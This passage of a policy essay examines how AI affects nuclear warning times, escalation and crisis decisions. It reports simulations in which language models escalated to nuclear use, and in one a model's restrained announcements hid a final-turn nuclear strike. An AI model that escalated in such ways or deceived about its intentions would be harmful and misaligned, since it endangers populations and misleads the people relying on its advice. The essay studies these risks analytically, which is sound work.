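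The most obvious remedy in the ship case is to mark every claim that came from AI and link it to its original source, but no experiment has tested this. It would take little effort, and it would have given the commanders a reason to ask questions before any aircraft took off. Readers will pay less attention to a label alone if nearly every report carries one, as may soon happen. The link is more useful because it lets them check the particular claim that matters.

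Three senior Democratic senators asked for investigations of the ship case and the strike on the school, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). In their letter, they call for standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Nobody can guarantee that, just as nobody can guarantee that human analysts will make no errors. A realistic standard would require a second, separate source before military forces act on a claim from AI.

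When CNN published its report, the US military had no common standard for verifying such claims. Different organisations used different tools and safety procedures, Schuler notes, while a January 2026 strategy aimed to make the whole force "AI-first". CNN's sources described similar earlier errors. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026.

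## Decision time and escalation

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to ask where the report came from. After a missile launch, the time left for such questions depends on how far the missiles have to fly and how many minutes the warning process takes.

### From launch to impact

Missiles can reach the United States from the other side of the planet in 30 minutes, or from a submarine near its coast in 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. In Global Zero's timeline, an infrared satellite detects a Russian launch after about one minute.

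Firing back also takes time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the American launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones. A land-based missile must then get clear of its silo before the incoming warheads explode. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that these missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President's decision. The President would therefore have to give the order at least roughly seven minutes before impact.

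| Minutes after launch | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects it | 1 | 1 |
| Last chance to order a launch from silos | 23 | 8 |
| Impact | 30 | 15 |

For a missile from Russia, radar confirmation comes after 10 to 15 minutes. That leaves 8 to 13 minutes for officers to assess the attack, reach the President and explain the options, and for the President to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who give the President less than ten minutes in total. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives "at best 2-3 minutes" for weighing options, probably because it allows more time for the earlier steps. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

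The deadline applies only to weapons that the attack might destroy. A submarine at sea can fire hours later, so its twelve-minute launch need not fit into the enemy missile's flight time. A critique from the Carter administration, also in the National Security Archive's collection, accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

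### Waiting for enough evidence

The statistician Abraham Wald showed the value of extra time during the Second World War, while looking for a way to inspect munitions without testing more of them than necessary. In his sequential test, an inspector reassesses the evidence after each item and stops once it is strong enough to accept or reject the batch, instead of fixing the number of items in advance.

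The test adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios:

log odds now = log odds at the start + log L₁ + log L₂ + …

The decision-maker acts if the total passes an upper threshold and dismisses the alarm if the total falls below a lower one. Between the two thresholds, the decision-maker should keep watching.

If evidence is measured in natural logarithms, each unit multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.7. If the initial chance of attack is one in a million, reaching even odds takes 13.8 units. Suppose a real attack supplies one unit a minute. After six minutes the odds have risen about 400-fold, but the estimated probability of an attack is still only 0.04%.

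| Probability at the start | Probability after six minutes of a real attack | Minutes to even odds | Minutes to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.04% | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| One in 1,000 (a serious alarm in calm times) | 29% | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 34% (the same alarm in the earlier crisis example) | 99.5% | 0.7 | 5.3 |

Six minutes can therefore be plenty in a crisis and far too little on a quiet day. The rate of one unit a minute is invented, and real evidence arrives less evenly. A crew may learn almost nothing between the satellite's report and the radar's, then gain seven units at once if the radar confirms nearly every real attack but only one in 1,000 false alarms. A deadline just before the radar report is much worse than one just after it.

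More time also makes a mistaken response less likely. If there is no attack, the evidence for one normally weakens, and an attack probability that started at one in 1,000 soon looks negligible. Wald's mathematics also shows that the chance of harmless events ever producing a likelihood ratio of a million in favour of an attack is at most one in a million, however long the observer watches. This assumes that the observer knows the true likelihood ratios, which nobody does for a fault that has never occurred before.

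The protection against false alarms depends on keeping the threshold fixed. If a commander needs a ratio of a million but settles for 400 because that is all that can be reached in six minutes, the limit on false alarms rises from one in a million to one in 400, a factor of about 2,500.

Psychologists have found that a model closely related to Wald's test gives a good description of quick decisions, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. When experimenters ask for speed, people mostly decide on weaker evidence and make more mistakes.

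Results for more complex judgements are mixed. In a 2016 experiment, Dalal AlQahtani and colleagues gave 42 resident doctors in Saudi Arabia eight written cases to diagnose. Doctors who kept hearing whether they were behind schedule made about 37% more errors than the others. But in 2014 Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told about 200 resident doctors either to work quickly or to be careful and thorough, and the careful group took longer without being more accurate. Extra time seems to help only if people have something useful to do with it. The doctors in both studies also knew the diseases from training and practice, and no president has had comparable practice with real attacks.

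### Can AI give leaders more time?

As Horowitz and colleagues hope, software might give leaders more time to decide by identifying missiles sooner, preparing the briefing while officers are still joining the call, and sending orders faster.

Saving even a little time could matter. In the example that starts at one in 1,000, two extra minutes would raise the probability after a real attack from 29% to 75%. Software could do even better by getting more evidence from the sensors. At 1.5 units of evidence a minute instead of one, the probability would reach 89% in six minutes.

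Software can only shorten processing delays. It can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner, so the Pentagon's five-second target for displaying alerts would make little difference if the next independent evidence is ten minutes away. Getting the same satellite data to the President a minute earlier helps only if the President uses that minute to wait for new evidence.

The opposing claim, which has some historical support, is that rivals and planners will use up whatever time AI saves. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, quoted by the National Security Archive, suggested that a "fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. Early-warning satellites came into service soon afterwards, and the ability to launch under attack became part of American war plans. Earlier detection gave leaders more time, but it also made launching before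 impact feasible.

Rivals can cancel gains in decision time by moving submarines closer or building faster weapons. AI itself may also make them feel less safe. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) warns that if software combined drone feeds, satellite data and social media into a full picture of an enemy's weapons, the enemy might conclude that it is vulnerable to a disarming first strike. A country that believes a rival can find all its mobile missiles has a reason to fire them sooner, even if the software doesn't work very well.

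Short warning times can also lead planners to want less human involvement. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles left so little time that the United States might need an automated system for retaliation.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Warnings, images and interpretations can arrive faster than people can absorb them. If software saves a president two minutes but adds assessments that take three minutes to review, the president has lost a minute. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 had a similar worry about conventional war.

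The claim that AI will give leaders more time to decide is most plausible for a country whose forces can survive an attack and whose procedures reserve the saved minutes for checking the warning. If its missiles are vulnerable and its rival is trying to find faster ways to threaten them, both sides may improve their software without gaining any time. Horowitz and colleagues argue more generally that countries afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will tolerate the riskiest uses of automation.

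### How one alert can lead to another

A false alarm can be dangerous even if nobody launches in response. One country may send crews to their bombers as a precaution, and its rival may detect the activity and take precautions of its own.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called the underlying problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined an armed homeowner who comes downstairs and finds an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he fears that the other, afraid of the same thing, is about to shoot.

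In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken argued that American and Soviet sensors had become so good at watching the other side's forces that the two militaries behaved like a single system, in which a precaution by one could set off precautions by the other within minutes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later stressed that both sides' command systems were vulnerable, which encouraged each side to plan for a quick launch.

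A simple model shows how much the strength of this connection matters. Suppose each alert triggers g further alerts on average. The expected total, including the original one, is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g).

One false alarm produces two alerts on average if g is 0.5, and ten if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and only something outside the model, such as a phone call or having no more forces to alert, would stop the process.

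AI could reduce false alarms and still increase the total number of alerts if closer surveillance raises g, the probability that one country's alert triggers an alert by its rival. Suppose AI cuts the alerts set off by false alarms from one a year to one every five years. If g also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected total stays at two alerts a year, and if g rises further, the total increases. A rise in g is plausible because a country can only respond to an alert it detects. If a country detects 60% of its rival's alerts and responds to 80% of those, g is 0.48. Raising detection to 95% would raise g to 0.76 and more than double the expected total, from 1.9 to 4.2 alerts per false alarm. Better surveillance could also lower g if it showed that the rival's activity was routine maintenance or an exercise.

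One country can limit the combined number of alerts by raising few in response to the other's. If Russia answers each American alert with an average of 0.9 alerts, but the United States answers each Russian alert with an average of only 0.2, an initial American alert leads to an expected total of about 2.3 alerts, including the first. If both countries averaged 0.9, the expected total would be ten.

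History suggests that g is usually well below 1. In October 1973 the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide during the war in the Middle East, and Soviet leaders decided not to raise theirs. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports, however, that in November 1983 the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

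A Soviet computer programme called VRYAN contributed to that scare. It estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials had fed it selected data that mostly confirmed their existing fears. It is an early example of leaders receiving computer analysis that reflected their own assumptions.

The model's main weakness is that it treats all alerts as equal. A few officers cancelling leave is very different from bombers taking off, and a country may ignore several small signs before reacting strongly to a large one. The model also leaves out how an alert by one side affects the other side's judgment of its next alarm. In the earlier example, where the chance of attack was 0.01% a week, an alarm was about 0.5% likely to be real. If leaders think the other side's alert makes an attack ten times as likely, they will judge the next alarm to be about 5% likely to be real.

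That update may be a mistake. If the rival raised its alert only because it saw the first country do so, it would probably have done the same whether or not it was planning an attack, so the alert is almost no evidence of one. Warning software should therefore have access to a record of its own side's military movements, which may be hard to arrange when different commands keep different secrets.

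### Language models in simulated crises

In a 2024 study of this kind of escalation, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose their actions at the same time, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

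| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model made nuclear threats far more often than it started an all-out war. None ever made any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear action, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

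GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. A deadline meant that the game would end on a known turn and that a player who was behind would lose, but it did not give the models less time to think. This situation is therefore more like that of a leader who must use missiles or lose them than that of an officer who has to read a radar screen quickly.

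The models also made a familiar warning error, which was to expect an opponent's past restraint to continue. In one game, GPT-5.2 had mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, sometimes after threatening more. Gemini noticed the gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one. Israel made a similar error before the 1973 war, when Egypt's earlier exercises had led it to expect only another exercise.

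Accidents played a large part in the results. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with one, though the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini started its one all-out war deliberately. One online critique is titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, but three cases are too few to support that ratio. The simulated accidents could only make an action more aggressive, whereas real breakdowns sometimes prevent an attack.

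These games are weak evidence of what a real president would do. The models had nothing to lose, and the game counted defeating the other side as a win. All three models also have more capable successors, which may behave differently. The results are more useful for judging AI as an adviser. If a model recommends restraint in an open-ended test, officials should not assume it will do so when the question includes a deadline. Payne recommends testing for this difference.

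In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues were more measured and also reported considerable overall agreement between the two.

Experts do not always show restraint either. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, some groups learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. These rates are far below those in Payne's games, but the scenarios differ too much for a direct comparison. The experts also knew that their decisions had no real consequences, which may have affected their choices.

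### What surveys add

Leaders may also give up decision time on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat is more persuasive if a machine will carry it out. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to attack its forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. Some versions of the threat were vague, some said Russia would respond with a nuclear weapon, and some added that AI would launch it automatically if Russia's warning systems detected such an attack.

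In the first experiment, with 800 members of the British public, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, when the threat was automated than when Putin would decide whether to carry it out. A second public experiment with milder wording again found that automation made the threat more believable, but did not clearly show that it made people more willing to back down.

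The third experiment surveyed 117 British members of parliament. They thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out the threat whether or not it was automated (39%), but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying an automated threat. They put the risk of an accident at 28% with automation and 26% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The MPs probably underestimated the risk of an accidental launch. If a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year and a machine launches on each one, the chance of an accidental launch during a one-month crisis is about 8%. If the crisis makes false alarms ten times as common, the chance is 57%. A person in charge might refuse to act on a false alarm, as Petrov did.

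Evidence from actual politicians is rare and valuable, but these MPs were answering a questionnaire, few of them will ever take part in a nuclear decision, and Russian leaders might see the benefits of automation differently. The experiments show that a government could be tempted to automate its threats, but they don't show that any government is about to do so.

Slovic and Lin describe a survey about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner without further American deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6% of those who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of those who read that it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

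When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%. But 40% now supported one strike or the other, mostly the smaller one, which looked moderate by comparison. A president's briefing also presents a list of options, and including an extreme one may make a slightly less extreme one look reasonable.

More accurate warning would not correct this, because the choice of threshold depends on the harm of a mistaken launch as well as the probability of attack. A leader who felt that two million deaths were no worse than 100,000 would underestimate that harm by a factor of 20. In the earlier example, this error would have the same effect as acting with three minutes' less evidence.

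The survey participants answered questions about starting a nuclear war, not about responding to an alarm, and they had no advisers and no responsibility for the outcome. Leaders may think harder about such numbers, but they may also have less time than someone filling in a questionnaire at home.

### Launching later

The most direct way to give leaders more time is to stop planning to launch on warning. If a country would retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its territory, a false alarm from a satellite or radar could not trigger a launch. Leaders could still use a warning to get to safety and put bombers in the air.

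The main objection is that vulnerable forces must be used quickly or not at all. The Arms Control Association attributes the American emphasis on speed to the "acute vulnerability" of the silos, bombers in their normal peacetime posture, and the command system. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cold War doctrine held that deterring a Soviet attack required the ability to retaliate promptly.

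The objection is weak for the American silos. The United States keeps more than half of its deployed warheads on submarines, so losing the silos would not leave it helpless. Suppose a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as losing the silo-based missiles. A president should launch them only if the odds of a real attack are at least ten to one. Reaching those odds from one in 1,000 would take about nine minutes of evidence at one unit a minute. In the crisis where 34% of alarms are real, it would take only three minutes, so launching on warning could be justified in some cases on this assumption. But few people would consider a mistaken nuclear war only ten times as bad as losing some missiles, and a higher ratio would require more evidence.

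The vulnerability of the command system is a more serious problem. Submarines that survive an attack can't retaliate if nobody is left to give the order or the order can't reach them. This is a good reason to invest in airborne command posts, backup communications and a clear line of succession. If those arrangements work, the vulnerability doesn't require a president to decide within six minutes.

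A delayed-response option could help. The president could authorise retaliation during the missiles' flight, to take effect only after sensors confirm nuclear explosions and to lapse if none occur. This would mean losing the silo-based missiles in a real attack in exchange for nearly conclusive evidence before retaliating. The weak point is the link between the sensors and the order, which would have to survive the attack and resist tampering.

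The Soviet Union built a similar system, known as Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A leader who trusted the system had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. In this respect it was much safer than the imaginary system in the British surveys, which fired as soon as its sensors detected an attack.

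Countries with smaller or more exposed forces have more reason to decide quickly. They can reduce that pressure by putting more weapons on submarines or mobile launchers, though better surveillance may gradually weaken that protection. Making forces hard to destroy at all times is safer than dispersing them in a crisis, because a sudden dispersal looks like preparation for war. Each country also benefits when its rival's forces are secure, since a rival that can safely wait is less likely to fire at it by mistake.

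Hotlines can reduce the chance that one side's alert provokes another. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. If such messages convincingly explained half the alerts that would otherwise provoke a response, g would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and the expected total number of alerts from ten to about two. Payne's simulated leaders, however, could not prove that an escalation was an accident, and some reasoned that the other side's misunderstanding might be useful.

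A denial alone is weak evidence, because a country that was attacking would deny it too. A message helps when the other side can check it, for example by comparing the announced path of a test rocket with its own radar data. It also has to reach the right people in time, which the notice of the Norwegian rocket in 1995 apparently did not. Regular contact would make both more likely, and Messmer calls for all nuclear-armed states to renew talks on strategic stability that cover how they see the role of AI. Direct lines between governments also depend on the other side being willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.
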